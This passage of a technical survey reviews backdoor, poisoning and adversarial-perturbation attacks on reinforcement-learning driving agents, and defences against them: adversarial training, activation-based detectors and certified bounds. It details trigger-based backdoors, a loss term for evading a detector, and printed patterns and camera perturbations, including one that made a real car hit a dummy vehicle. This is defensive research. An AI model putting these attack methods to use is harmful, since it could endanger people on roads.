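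At first, similar manoeuvres, such as a single car passing, also triggered the backdoor, and the agent then failed in 78% to 100% of episodes. An ordinary test drive would soon reveal this flaw, so the researchers added training examples in which the agent kept driving correctly during similar manoeuvres. The failure rate for these manoeuvres then fell to at most 13%.

Chen and colleagues report success against all three algorithms in their main comparison, but their figures are less consistent. On the hardest roads, a poisoned agent that had learned by imitation failed in 31% of episodes with the trigger and 35% without it, so the trigger did not make it fail more often. Even without the trigger, poisoning raised the failure rate of BCQ, another offline method, from 0% to 37% on those roads, which a developer with a clean agent for comparison would notice.

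### Tampering without a trigger

An attacker can also ruin the driving policy outright. Hosseini and Qadir did this to a PPO agent in a simulation of Duckietown, a small robotics platform with model roads and camera-equipped cars. According to Duckietown's summary of their study, small changes to the observations made the agent drive in circles, and false rewards made it drive the wrong way along the road.

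This attack is poisoning but not a backdoor, because the agent drives badly without a trigger. An ordinary test drive would therefore expose it. The attack would do more lasting harm to a car that keeps learning on the road, where no final test separates training from use. The summary gives no success rates, and Hosseini and Qadir leave testing the attacks on the physical DuckieBot to future work.

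### Looking for a backdoor in a trained network

Most methods for finding backdoors come from image classification, and they transfer poorly to reinforcement learning. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that forces the same output on every input. Kiourti and colleagues found that it recovered something close to their trigger patch when the backdoor forced one action. It failed when the backdoor produced random actions, because the trigger no longer led to one consistent output.

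Activation clustering sorts a network's internal responses into two groups, in the hope that responses to triggered inputs will form one of them. It failed in the Atari experiment and in both the SUMO and highway-env studies. In the Atari experiment, the triggered inputs separated when the researchers used three groups, but a defender would not know to choose three. A trigger that consists of a sequence of manoeuvres is even harder to detect, because each observation in it may look normal on its own.

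Chen and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor during training by smoothing the cars' recorded paths. This cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target action was sudden braking, but did not change the failure rate when the target action was a left turn.

### Access, and what is known about DDQN and A3C

An attacker who plants a backdoor does most of the work before the car is on the road. They need access to the training process, the simulator, the data or the finished network, which is more than many run-time attackers have. Afterwards, they may need only a car to trigger the backdoor, without having to alter the victim's sensor data, know its current weights or compute a perturbation before the next frame arrives. The backdoor also lasts, and every vehicle that uses the same network carries it.

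None of the four driving studies attacks a DDQN or A3C agent. Yu and Liu's victim agents come closest to DDQN, and the Atari agents of Kiourti and colleagues come closest to A3C. Both attacks look easy to adapt to DDQN and A3C driving agents, but this is an inference from how the algorithms learn.

DQN and DDQN differ only in how they estimate the value of the next state, and a crash that ends the episode has no next state. Both would therefore train the value of the action that causes the crash towards the false reward of 2.5. Their targets for the steps leading up to the crash would still differ, which might change how quickly the backdoor forms.

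An attacker could also plant a backdoor in an A3C agent by compromising one of its parallel workers. With 16 equally fast workers, the compromised one would supply 6.25% of the training experience, 250 times the share that Kiourti and colleagues altered. However, A3C discards experience after using it once, so the attacker would have to tamper with it during training. A DDQN keeps past steps in a replay memory, where one altered step can affect many updates.

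## Training and detection as defences

The most common defence against altered observations is adversarial training, in which the agent learns while under attack. Other defences do not change the trained network. A detector can check for signs of an attack as the car drives, and a calculation can show how much any perturbation within ε could change the network's output. All of these defences need testing against attackers who know about them, because an attack designed for an unprotected agent may fail at first but succeed once the attacker adapts it.

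### Training against the worst perturbation

In its ideal form, adversarial training is a max-min problem. The agent looks for the policy π that earns the highest return when the attacker always responds with the most harmful perturbations:

max_π min_ν E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], with aₜ drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ))

Here ν is the attacker's rule for altering observations, and it can change each input value by at most ε. The agent sees only ν(sₜ), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state sₜ.

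Finding the worst rule ν for even one fixed policy is a reinforcement-learning problem, and the worst rule changes whenever the policy does. Training methods therefore use a particular attack in place of the true minimum, and the agent may learn to withstand only that attack. FGSM, for example, tries a single perturbation per observation. If training changes the network so that the gradient at the original frame points in a harmless direction, FGSM stops working, but a harmful perturbation may still exist within ε, and an attack that searches for longer can find it.

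Training against an attacker that never changes its strategy can make an agent more vulnerable to other attackers. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) retrained a car-following network against one fixed hostile car. The retrained network crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 episodes against newly trained hostile cars, up from 800 before retraining.

Robustness can also make normal driving worse. The agent cannot distinguish an altered observation from a genuine one, so its action must be acceptable in every situation the observation might represent. If the observed gap to the car ahead is 20 metres and ε is 0.03 on a scale of 200 metres, the observation could be off by up to 6 metres, and the true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 26 metres. An agent that has to be safe at 14 metres will brake too early when the gap really is 20. The lane-changing agents of Zhang and colleagues lost more than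 half of their normal reward after retraining, and one network retrained by Kuutti and colleagues kept an average headway of 21 seconds instead of two.

### Early results with DDQN and A3C

Pattanaik and colleagues took DDQN agents that could already balance the pole or get the car up the hill and trained them further under their gradient attack. At each step, the attack altered the observation, the agent acted on it, and the simulator returned the true consequences. This exposed the agents to many situations they would normally have avoided. The researchers compare this to robust control, which maximises the average of the worst returns instead of all returns.

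The retrained DDQN agents coped better than the ordinary agents with physical changes, such as a heavier cart, a longer pole or a different engine power. In mountain car, the improvement was clearest when the engine was barely strong enough to climb the hill. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

Although the retrained agents tolerated a longer pole, the study does not test them against altered observations, even those from the attack used in training. Its pseudocode also does not specify whether the DDQN update uses the true observation or the altered one. If it uses the true one, the agents learned to recover from bad situations, but not to interpret altered observations correctly. The paper is therefore early evidence that adversarial training can help a DDQN, but it does not show that such training protects against attacks.

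Kos and Song continued training an A3C agent that had mastered Pong, perturbing every frame with either random noise or FGSM with ε at 0.001 or 0.005. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resistant to FGSM attacks, and retraining with FGSM may have helped more. The protection extended to FGSM perturbations much larger or smaller than those in training.

They warn that the retrained agent may still be vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, which search for longer than FGSM, though they consider these attacks often extremely slow to run against an agent. Speed matters less if the attacker prepares one perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame, as Tekgul and Marchal did.

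Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent chose most often for many altered versions of a single frame. Small changes in the image led to different actions, and the map looked even more fragmented after retraining. If other frames show the same pattern, retraining may have moved the harmful perturbations without removing them.

### Training an attacker and a driver together

In newer methods, the attacker keeps learning while the driver does. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Fan and colleagues, introduces one such method, IGCARL. Its attacker is a SAC agent rewarded only for collisions, so it can learn sequences of perturbations that cause a crash several steps later. Many earlier methods trained drivers against attackers that chose the most disruptive perturbation for the current step only. At each step, the IGCARL attacker chooses a target acceleration for the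 driver, and 50 small gradient steps compute a perturbation meant to produce it.

The driver has an actor and two critics, and it must satisfy two constraints as it learns:

- **Collision risk.** The attacker's own critics estimate how likely an action is to lead to a collision. On unaltered observations, the driver must choose actions that these critics rate as low-risk.
- **Consistency.** The driver's acceleration must change little when the attacker alters the observation.

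Each constraint C has a penalty weight λ, which the algorithm adjusts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (C − threshold))

The weight increases while the driving agent violates the constraint and decreases once the agent satisfies it. The first constraint protects normal driving, because an agent trained only under attack may start to misinterpret unaltered observations.

Wei and colleagues' *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* presents CARRL, a defence against attackers that strike rarely. CARRL's attacker is a PPO agent limited to five attacks per episode. This attacker learns which acceleration to aim for only from the steps where it attacks, because the target acceleration has no effect on the other steps.

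Wei and colleagues train a SAC driving agent and an attacker in turns. Because attacks are rare, an ordinary replay memory would contain few examples of them. The researchers therefore store attacked and normal steps in separate memories and draw half of each training batch from each memory. They apply a consistency constraint like IGCARL's only to the attacked steps.

Both studies use the left turn in SUMO and compare their methods with the same six agents. The PPO, SAC and TD3 agents are unprotected. SAC-Lag and FNI are designed for safe driving but not for resisting attacks. DARRL is the only one of the six trained under attack. Both new methods protect modern actor-critic agents, and neither study tests a DDQN or A3C agent. The table shows the percentage of turns completed without a collision.

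| ε | IGCARL | Best baseline in that study | CARRL | Best baseline in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 (several) | 100 | 100 (PPO, FNI) |
| 0.01 | 96.00 | 99.20 (SAC) | – | – |
| 0.03 | 74.50 | 57.25 (DARRL) | 96.33 | 68.00 (SAC-Lag) |
| 0.05 | 87.17 | 68.17 (DARRL) | 95.60 | 48.17 (SAC-Lag) |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61.33 | 38.67 (SAC-Lag) |

Fan and colleagues' method, IGCARL, beat DARRL by 19 percentage points at an ε of 0.05. They report the lead as 27.9%, which is the relative improvement. At an ε of 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than an unprotected SAC driver.

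With ε at 0.07, CARRL completed 61.33% of turns, compared with 38.67% for the best baseline, but it crashed in all the remaining episodes. Its collision rate rose from 4.40% at ε = 0.05 to 38.67% at ε = 0.07, so its protection weakened abruptly as the perturbations grew.

IGCARL and DARRL both had higher success rates at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.03. An attacker allowed 0.05 can also use every perturbation allowed at 0.03, so the best attack on a given driver cannot do less harm as ε rises. Either the researchers trained different drivers for each ε, or the attack at 0.05 was well short of the worst case.

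CARRL also slowed the car. Without an attack, it averaged 10.98 metres per second, compared with 12.97 for the PPO driver, which also completed every turn. The IGCARL car was only about 4% slower than its PPO counterpart. Slower driving may prevent some collisions, and testing an unprotected driver limited to CARRL's speed would measure that effect.

Wei and colleagues also removed the limit of five attacks and compared CARRL with a variant trained under continuous attack. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower and its success rate 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, like the other differences in the paper, the share of episodes that ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. In those episodes the car had probably stopped or slowed to a crawl, which is better than a collision but would still let an attacker block the junction.

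Both attackers have white-box access to the protected driver, which makes the tests stronger than replaying attacks made for another network. But neither study describes training a new attacker from scratch against the finished driver, which is how Gleave and colleagues defeated their retrained robots. Both attackers also use steps of ε/50, which may leave part of the permitted change unused. The driving success rates therefore show resistance only to these attackers, and a stronger search could lower those rates.

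### Comparing a network's activity with normal driving

An attack that changes the chosen action must also change the activity inside the network. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, mainly from the University of Cagliari, use this to build a detector, which they test on a PPO driver in highway-env.

The driving agent's network has two layers of 256 units, which together output 512 numbers at every step. The researchers recorded these numbers at one random step from each of 500 episodes of normal driving and used them to train 11 standard anomaly detectors. Each detector gives a new step a higher score the further the network's activity departs from the recorded pattern. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car takes a fail-safe action, such as stopping in the emergency lane. The detectors are trained without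 attack data, so they do not depend on a particular kind of perturbation.

In the tests, targeted PGD attacks forced the driving agent to keep braking, accelerating or changing lanes. Pintor and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attacked step gets a higher score than a normal one. At the largest perturbation, the AUC ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and nine of the 11 detectors reached at least 0.99 on all three attacks.

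For the driving test, the researchers chose one of the best detectors, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. They set its threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of normal steps. Its AUC rounds to 1.00 and is therefore at least 0.995, so the detector must have caught at least 95% of attacked steps at this threshold. With the detector active, crash rates under attack fell sharply.

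A false-alarm rate of 10% per step is very high for a car. If the alarms were independent, 98.5% of normal 40-step drives would include at least one. Steps within a drive resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but at least one drive in ten would still end in an unnecessary emergency stop. The high AUC does not show how many attacks the detector would miss if its threshold allowed only, say, one false alarm in 100,000 steps.

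The fall in crash rates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers end the episode when the alarm sounds and assume that the car stops safely. Even a random alarm would therefore prevent some of the recorded crashes. Comparing the detector with a random alarm would show how much of the benefit comes from detecting attacks.

The largest perturbation is easy to detect partly because it changes the input so much. The study limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to at most 3. With inputs between 0 and 1, a limit of 3 lets the attacker move nine values across their whole range. The AUC figures cover only this size, although the crash tests include smaller ones.

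The attackers in this study did not know about the detector. Their perturbations minimise a loss L that measures how far the driver is from choosing the target action y′. An informed attacker could add the detector's score D to that loss:

minimise L(x + δ, y′) + c · D(x + δ)

The coefficient c sets how strongly the attack favours inputs that look normal to the detector. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate its internal activity, and could train a similar detector if the original were secret. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind to bypass ten detectors for image classifiers. The driving detector has not been tested this way, so its results apply only to attackers who do not try to evade it.

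### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

A third approach, from Everett, Lütjens and How's *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), calculates how low each action value could be if the true observation lay anywhere within ε of the one received. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower bound, so the defence does not depend on guessing the attack. The method, CARRL, is unrelated to the driving method of the same name.

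Suppose a DQN driver assigns a value of 1.4 to carrying on and 1.0 to braking, so it would normally carry on. If another car may be closer than it appears, carrying on could be worth as little as −2.0, while braking is worth at least 0.7. The protected agent brakes because braking has the better worst-case value.

Computing the exact minimum for a deep network is too slow for a moving robot, so the method passes ranges through the network instead. Each input starts with a range from s − ε to s + ε. At each unit, the method bounds the weighted sum z between a lowest value l and a highest value u. The unit then applies a ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If l and u have the same sign, the result is simple. If z could be either positive or negative, the method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

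u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For l = −1 and u = 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. At z = 1, the true output is 1, while the lines give 0.75 and 1.5. The slack makes the calculation fast, but it can build up over many layers and make the final bound far lower than the true minimum.

The defence needs no retraining. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first version of the work, describes training an ordinary DQN on clean observations and using the bounds only afterwards, when it chooses actions. The later paper reports greater robustness to noise and attacks in a pedestrian-avoidance simulation, cart-pole and Pong. The same calculation would work on a DDQN, which also outputs one value per action, but the experiments used DQN and did not include a road-driving simulator.

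Unlike the detector's results, the bound holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, provided that no perturbation exceeds ε. The guarantee fails if the designer assumes too small an ε. Too large an ε makes the driver overcautious, which an informed attacker could exploit by making a distant car appear slightly closer until the driver brakes on an open road. The bound does not cover high-contrast patches, hostile cars or altered steering commands.

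The guarantee covers only the network's value estimates, so if the network overestimates the value of carrying on, the lower bound can also be too high. Double DQN generally reduces overestimation, which might make its bounds more useful, but this would need testing.

### From a safe step to a safe trip

A certificate can also show that no perturbation within ε would change the chosen action. Zhang and colleagues use such certificates for DQN agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. If the action stays the same, so do the reward and the outcome of that step. But each certificate covers only one observation. If each step of a 30-step left turn had a 95% chance of being certified, independently of the others, only 21% of turns would be certified at every step. The learned attackers in SUMO often needed only about three attacks,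 and they could attack only at uncertified steps.

For continuous controls, a certificate can only limit how much the action changes, and small changes add up over time. A sustained acceleration error of 0.5 metres per second squared puts a car 2.25 metres out of position after three seconds. Fan and colleagues also found that local stability did not ensure safe driving. When they perturbed five individual observations, TD3 appeared the most stable of the baselines, but it completed only 5.33% of left turns under attack at an ε of 0.05.

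*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) uses bounds during training to account for later steps. For each next situation, the algorithm calculates a range for every action value and works out which actions an attacker might be able to force. Suppose the ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 for braking, 0.7 to 1.1 for coasting and −4.3 to −3.7 for accelerating. An attacker might make the agent coast instead of brake, but could not make it accelerate. A separate critic then learns from the worst action in this set:

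y = r + γ · Q_worst(s′, â)

where â is the action in the set with the lowest value according to that critic. Repeated over many steps, this estimates the return under a long series of attacks without running any particular one. The agent also trains hardest for consistency in situations where its best and worst actions differ most in value. The estimate is still the output of a trained network, however, so it does not guarantee the return of a whole trip.

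*CROP* (2021) offers two certificates for Q-learning. One covers a single action, and the other gives a lower bound on the total reward when an attacker may perturb every step. The second comes closer to describing a whole drive, but how useful it is for safety depends on how the reward is defined. In the left-turn task, a car can earn 14 points and still crash, so a guaranteed return of 10 would not rule out a collision. To certify safety, a designer would have to bound the probability of a crash directly or define the reward so that a car that crashes always scores below the guaranteed return.

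## From simulator to real vehicles

Saying that a physical attack on a driving agent works can mean that a printed pattern still changes the network's output when filmed by a camera, that the pattern changes what a physical robot does, or that the attack endangers a real car and the people around it. Each claim needs separate evidence. A printed pattern can change the network's output without pushing a robot off its path, and a toy robot's wrong turn is weak evidence about a car in traffic.

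Researchers have tried few of the attacks on DQN and A3C driving agents in any of these tests. Yang and colleagues, for example, attacked their agents in the Donkey Car simulator but not on the model car it simulates. On a real road, an attacker faces obstacles that a simulator removes or reduces, from gaining access to the car's input to overcoming its emergency brakes and its driver.

### Turning altered pixels into a printed pattern

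In a simulator, the attacker edits the network's inputs directly, but on a real car they first need a way to reach them. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Malware in a software update could alter the camera images of a whole fleet, and a wireless device on a car's internal network could alter those of a single vehicle. An attacker with neither could show an adversarial pattern on a monitor fixed to the back of the car ahead. In *AD²* (2026), the attacker disturbs the camera with acoustic or electromagnetic signals. Attacks of this kind seriously degraded driving in CARLA even when they affected only some of the frames, but they have not yet been tested amid the interference found on real streets.

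A printed pattern needs no such access, but a printer cannot reproduce a change of a quarter of a grey level, and daylight alters whatever it does produce. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, built both problems into their search for a pattern. Their victims were steering networks that had learned from human driving, not by reinforcement, and the pattern went on a roadside billboard. Each pixel colour p′ gets a non-printability score, which multiplies its distances from all the colours P that the printer can produce:

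NPS(p′) = Π |p′ − p|, over all p in P

A printable colour has a score of zero, and the search favours low scores. To correct for lighting, the researchers first filmed a board of a single known colour. If a yellow with red and green values of 255 appears in the video with values of 200, the search allows for a loss of 55 in both.

The pattern also has to work from many distances and angles. The researchers drove past the plain board along three slightly different lines and searched for one pattern Δ that did well across all the frames:

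maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), Aᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a frame, pᵢ projects the pattern onto the board in that frame, f is the steering network, and L measures how far its output is from the correct angle Aᵢ. A change to the pattern that helps the attack at 20 metres may weaken it at 5 metres, so for each frame the search alters only the few pixels with the most influence.

For the test, the researchers put up a board measuring about 1.8 by 1.2 metres beside a straight campus road. A person drove towards it at 20 miles per hour, and the camera recorded from about 30 metres away until the car passed it. The table compares the average steering error that the search predicted with the error on the new footage.

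| Light | Intended direction | Predicted error | Error on film | Frames with an error above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |

All six patterns still had an effect after being printed and filmed, but it was only 32% to 77% of the predicted effect. Zhou, Li and colleagues understate the loss when they call it slight in many cases.

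The 19.8° threshold is meant to mark dangerous errors. It comes from the formula v · t · sin(error), which gives a sideways movement of one metre in a third of a second at this speed. The formula assumes the car immediately travels in the direction of the error, but a real car turns gradually. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, turning the front wheels by 19.8° would move the car about 0.6 metres sideways in that time. If the angle refers to the steering wheel, as in one of the study's datasets, and the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel, the car would move about 4 centimetres.

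The researchers had no autonomous vehicle and ran the network on the video afterwards, so the network's output did not affect the steering and the car stayed in its lane.

### A printed patch and a toy robot

Pan, Xiao and colleagues attacked a plain DQN that controlled an Anki Vector, a palm-sized toy robot with a camera. They believe it was the first attack on a physical robot trained with deep reinforcement learning. The robot moved around a small enclosure and could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for each move forward and lost 10 for a collision, and an episode ended when it hit the wall or after 200 steps.

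The attacker starts from the robot's current camera image I and picks as the target a′ the action with the worst value. They then search for an altered image I′ that produces this action under many conditions at once:

I′ = argmin Σᵢ Σⱼ CE(π(u(I′; I, Kᵢ, Tⱼ)), a′)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. Each mask Kᵢ pastes a different rectangle of the altered image into the clean one, so that any part of the pattern can work on its own. Each transformation Tⱼ rotates the result or changes its contrast or brightness, to allow for variation in printing and lighting and for a patch that is mounted crookedly. The function u combines these steps. One version of the attack used the network's gradients, and a black-box version estimated them with the adaptive sampling method the researchers had used in TORCS.

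They printed the result, cut out a random piece and mounted it in front of the robot or slightly to one side, above or below. For each position, they turned the robot to 50 viewing angles between 60 degrees left and 60 degrees right.

| Position of the patch | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
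| Left | 33% | 29% |

The black-box patch did worse at every position, but only by 4 to 10 percentage points, so an attacker who could query the robot's network would lose little by not having its weights. Placement mattered more, as the white-box patch did 22 points worse on the left than on the front, even though the search method allowed for imperfect mounting.

The results include no blank sheet or random pattern of the same size for comparison. With only three actions, a robot may pick the wrong one simply because an unfamiliar object fills part of its view, as CarRacing agents sometimes did when shown random patches. The number of measurements is also unclear. Since 55% of 50 is 27.5, the researchers must have measured some angles more than once.

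These rates measure wrong actions, not collisions. A robot that turns left instead of right can often turn back at the next step, and if it hits the wall, it is moving slowly and loses 10 points. A crash rate for a road vehicle would be the number of crashes per approach to the pattern, and the researchers counted neither in the Vector experiment. They also spread the viewing angles evenly, whereas a car passes through them in an order that depends on its speed and route.

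### Twenty decisions before the pattern

Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a pattern that is visible to its camera from 30 metres away. The car reaches the pattern in two seconds. A controller that chooses an action ten times a second makes 20 decisions in that time, one every 1.5 metres. It makes 15 of them before the car is within 7.5 metres, while the pattern is still small in the camera image.

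To leave its lane, the car has to steer the wrong way for some time. If the false steering accelerates it sideways at 2 metres per second squared, moving one metre takes a second, or ten consecutive decisions. A real car also responds late. Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues (2022) found in *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their car took noticeably longer to carry out a steering command than the simulated car did, and they trained a small network to reproduce the delay in their simulator. With such a delay, a single wrong command would barely turn the wheels before the next command replaced it.

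A single-frame success rate can't be turned into a crash rate by multiplication, because a crash requires enough errors in the same direction at a place where they matter. With the 55% from the Vector robot, the chance that all 20 decisions go wrong would be 0.55²⁰, or about six in a million, and the chance that at least one goes wrong would be 1 − 0.45²⁰, which is almost exactly 1. Neither figure is the chance of a crash, which doesn't require 20 errors but does require more than one.

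Both calculations also treat the frames as independent trials, although neighbouring frames show nearly the same view. A patch might work at every angle within 33 degrees of straight ahead and at none beyond. Tested evenly up to 60 degrees on each side, it would succeed 55% of the time, but a car driving straight at it would choose wrongly at every decision. If the same 55% of successes were scattered at random, the chance of ten wrong decisions in a row among the 20 would be 1.4%.

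Self-correction complicates this further, and tests on recorded video leave it out even when the video comes from real roads. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) computed a single perturbation for each of 14 simulated and real driving videos. These perturbations changed the average steering output of three networks, none of them trained by reinforcement learning, by 3.5 to 29 degrees. But each video continued along its original route regardless of what the network predicted, so the experiment did not test how the networks would steer a car on the road.

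In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked steering networks while the networks were driving. They had trained the networks by imitation for two simulators and for a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. Their stronger attack uses an FGSM step to raise or lower the steering output directly, to send the vehicle right or left. They injected the perturbation through the robot's messaging software, so the test did not involve printing or filming it.

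They report that all three networks were vulnerable but give figures for only one simulator, where steering runs from −1 to 1. The weakest perturbation they computed for each frame moved the steering by 0.14 on average, while random noise 80 times as strong moved it by 0.03. A single perturbation used for all frames never moved it by more than 0.13. Strengthening this fixed perturbation eventually stopped helping because it pushed the steering the intended way in some places and the opposite way in others. The researchers say the attack also worked on the Turtlebot, but they don't report how far or how often the robot drove off course.

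### Other sensors, emergency brakes and the driver

The clearest evidence of danger to a full-size vehicle comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Zhou, Chen and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can fit to more than 250 car models. Its network estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead but is not a reinforcement-learning agent. Separate software decides how hard to accelerate or brake.

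The attack changes only pixels that show the car ahead, making that car seem farther away. It begins when the victim is closing in and the gap is shorter than a safe headway of two to three seconds. OpenPilot's camera delivers 20 frames per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds to compute each perturbation. That is too little time to start from scratch, so the attacker moves and resizes the previous frame's perturbation to fit the car ahead, then continues improving it.

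Adding a second sensor does not necessarily correct the false distance. Suppose the car ahead is 30 metres away and the radar measures this correctly, but the camera estimate is 45 metres. If the system gives the camera a weight of 0.6, the combined estimate is 39 metres, still 9 metres too far. The usual method for combining the readings, a Kalman filter, also allows for a certain amount of random noise, and the researchers kept their perturbation within that range. In their tests, adding radar did not prevent the collisions.

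They then added emergency braking and a simulated driver to OpenPilot in CARLA. The driver notices any warning or odd behaviour at once and brakes 2.5 seconds later. Without these protections, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. It still succeeded in 82.6% of runs with the driver when emergency braking was either off or relied on the same corrupted camera. Emergency braking with its own clean camera lowered this to 48.7%. At least one protection activated in every run, but often too late, because the false distance changed the car's speed gradually and gave no early sign of trouble. Attacks at random moments succeeded in only 3.5% of runs, even without protections.

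The simulated driver also watches the camera display for visible interference. The success rate of 82.6% applies if the driver overlooks an average change of up to 15% in the altered pixels. If the driver noticed a change of 1%, the rate would fall to 20.4%, and noticing a change of 0.5% would stop the attack altogether. In a study with 30 people, most of the perturbations were almost imperceptible, so drivers are unlikely to notice such small changes.

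The researchers repeated the attack on a 2020 Lexus, again by altering the images in software. On the road, they ran two copies of the network and gave the altered images only to the copy that did not control the car. The attack added an average of 15.3 metres to the estimated distance. For the full test, they built a dummy car from plastic pipe, attached a photograph of a car's rear to it, and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres with its cruise speed set to 28 miles per hour. Without the attack, it slowed to about 5 miles per hour and followed the dummy. Under attack, it hit the dummy even though emergency braking activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, less than the 2.5 seconds that the researchers take as an average driver's reaction time.

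An error of 15 metres is enough to explain the collision. To slow from 28 to 5 miles per hour, the Lexus has to lose about 10.3 metres per second. At 3.5 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that OpenPilot's safety checks allow, it would close the gap by about 15 metres while slowing. A car that overestimates the gap by 15 metres will therefore start braking when there is no room left.

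The test used one car, one software version and a dummy. Plastic pipe reflects radar much less than a metal car body, so the Lexus might have had a better chance of avoiding the collision with a real car ahead. Zhou, Chen and colleagues also warn that other vehicles may have additional safety checks. Even so, an attack on a camera image caused a full-size car to hit an object, which none of the work on DDQN or A3C agents has shown.

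### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have also tested printed attacks on commercial cars, with less consistent results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed-limit signs that repeatedly fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving. The attack targeted a classifier rather than a driving agent, and testing one car could not show how common the weakness was.

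*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025) tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. The attacks used stickers meant to keep the car from detecting a stop sign or a 25-mile-per-hour sign. Because the commercial systems are closed, the researchers computed the stickers on public surrogate networks and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

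Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. A particular sticker can therefore be completely reliable against a particular car, and the low average mainly means that an attacker cannot count on having the right combination.

Part of the reason seems to be that once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and, for simplicity, that they are independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment would succeed overall 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while a fake sign with just a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment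 would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). When Wang, Xie and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some white-box hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less.

A simple DDQN or A3C driver would not have this protection. If the agent's input is the last four frames, at ten frames per second, a sign is gone from that input half a second after it was last visible. An attacker could leave the earlier frames alone and hide the sign only during the last part of the approach.

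Other tests of complete systems also show that an attack's success against one component is a poor guide to what the car will do. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect the driving system as a whole, because tracking, planning and control absorbed the errors. It also cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time. It therefore argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

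### Reinforcement learning on full-size cars

Maramotti and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator with Delayed A3C, a variant of A3C in which each worker sends its updates to the shared network only at the end of an episode. The policy then drove a real, full-size car through a district of Parma, Italy, including streets outside its training area. It set the steering and acceleration every 100 milliseconds, on roads with speed limits of 4 to 8.3 metres per second.

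The test was easier than ordinary driving because the policy was trained without traffic and drove on roads free of obstacles. It was also easier because the policy received four simplified maps of the surrounding 50 by 50 metres instead of camera images. These maps showed the drivable area, the planned path, stop lines and obstacles, and the car's perception and localisation software produced them using a detailed stored map. The policy also received five numbers, such as the current speed and the speed limit.

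This design changes what an attacker can do. Black lines on the road, which misled the A3C network in CARLA, would affect the Parma policy only if they caused the perception software to mark the drivable area incorrectly. The planned path would still come from the stored map. An attacker with access to the car's software could perturb the four maps directly, much as FGSM perturbs a stack of frames, but this would require far more access than painting lines on the road. Maramotti and colleagues tested how smoothly and accurately the car drove, but did not test it against attacks.

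Other actor-critic agents have driven real cars. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a DDPG agent learned to follow a lane from a single camera, training entirely on the car. Its developers describe it as the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to drive a real car. In *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a PPO agent trained in simulation explored a car park in a full-size research vehicle. In the most demanding example, the driving policy in *DriveZero* (2026) has run on a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. Like the Parma policy, it relies on separate software to detect other vehicles and map the road.

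None of these cars used a DDQN, though a less prominent project may have. A DDQN steers in coarse steps, which would make the ride rough. The projects also don't appear to have included any attacks on the cars. The 2018 lane follower would be the most natural target for the camera attacks developed in simulators, because it took its input straight from a camera.

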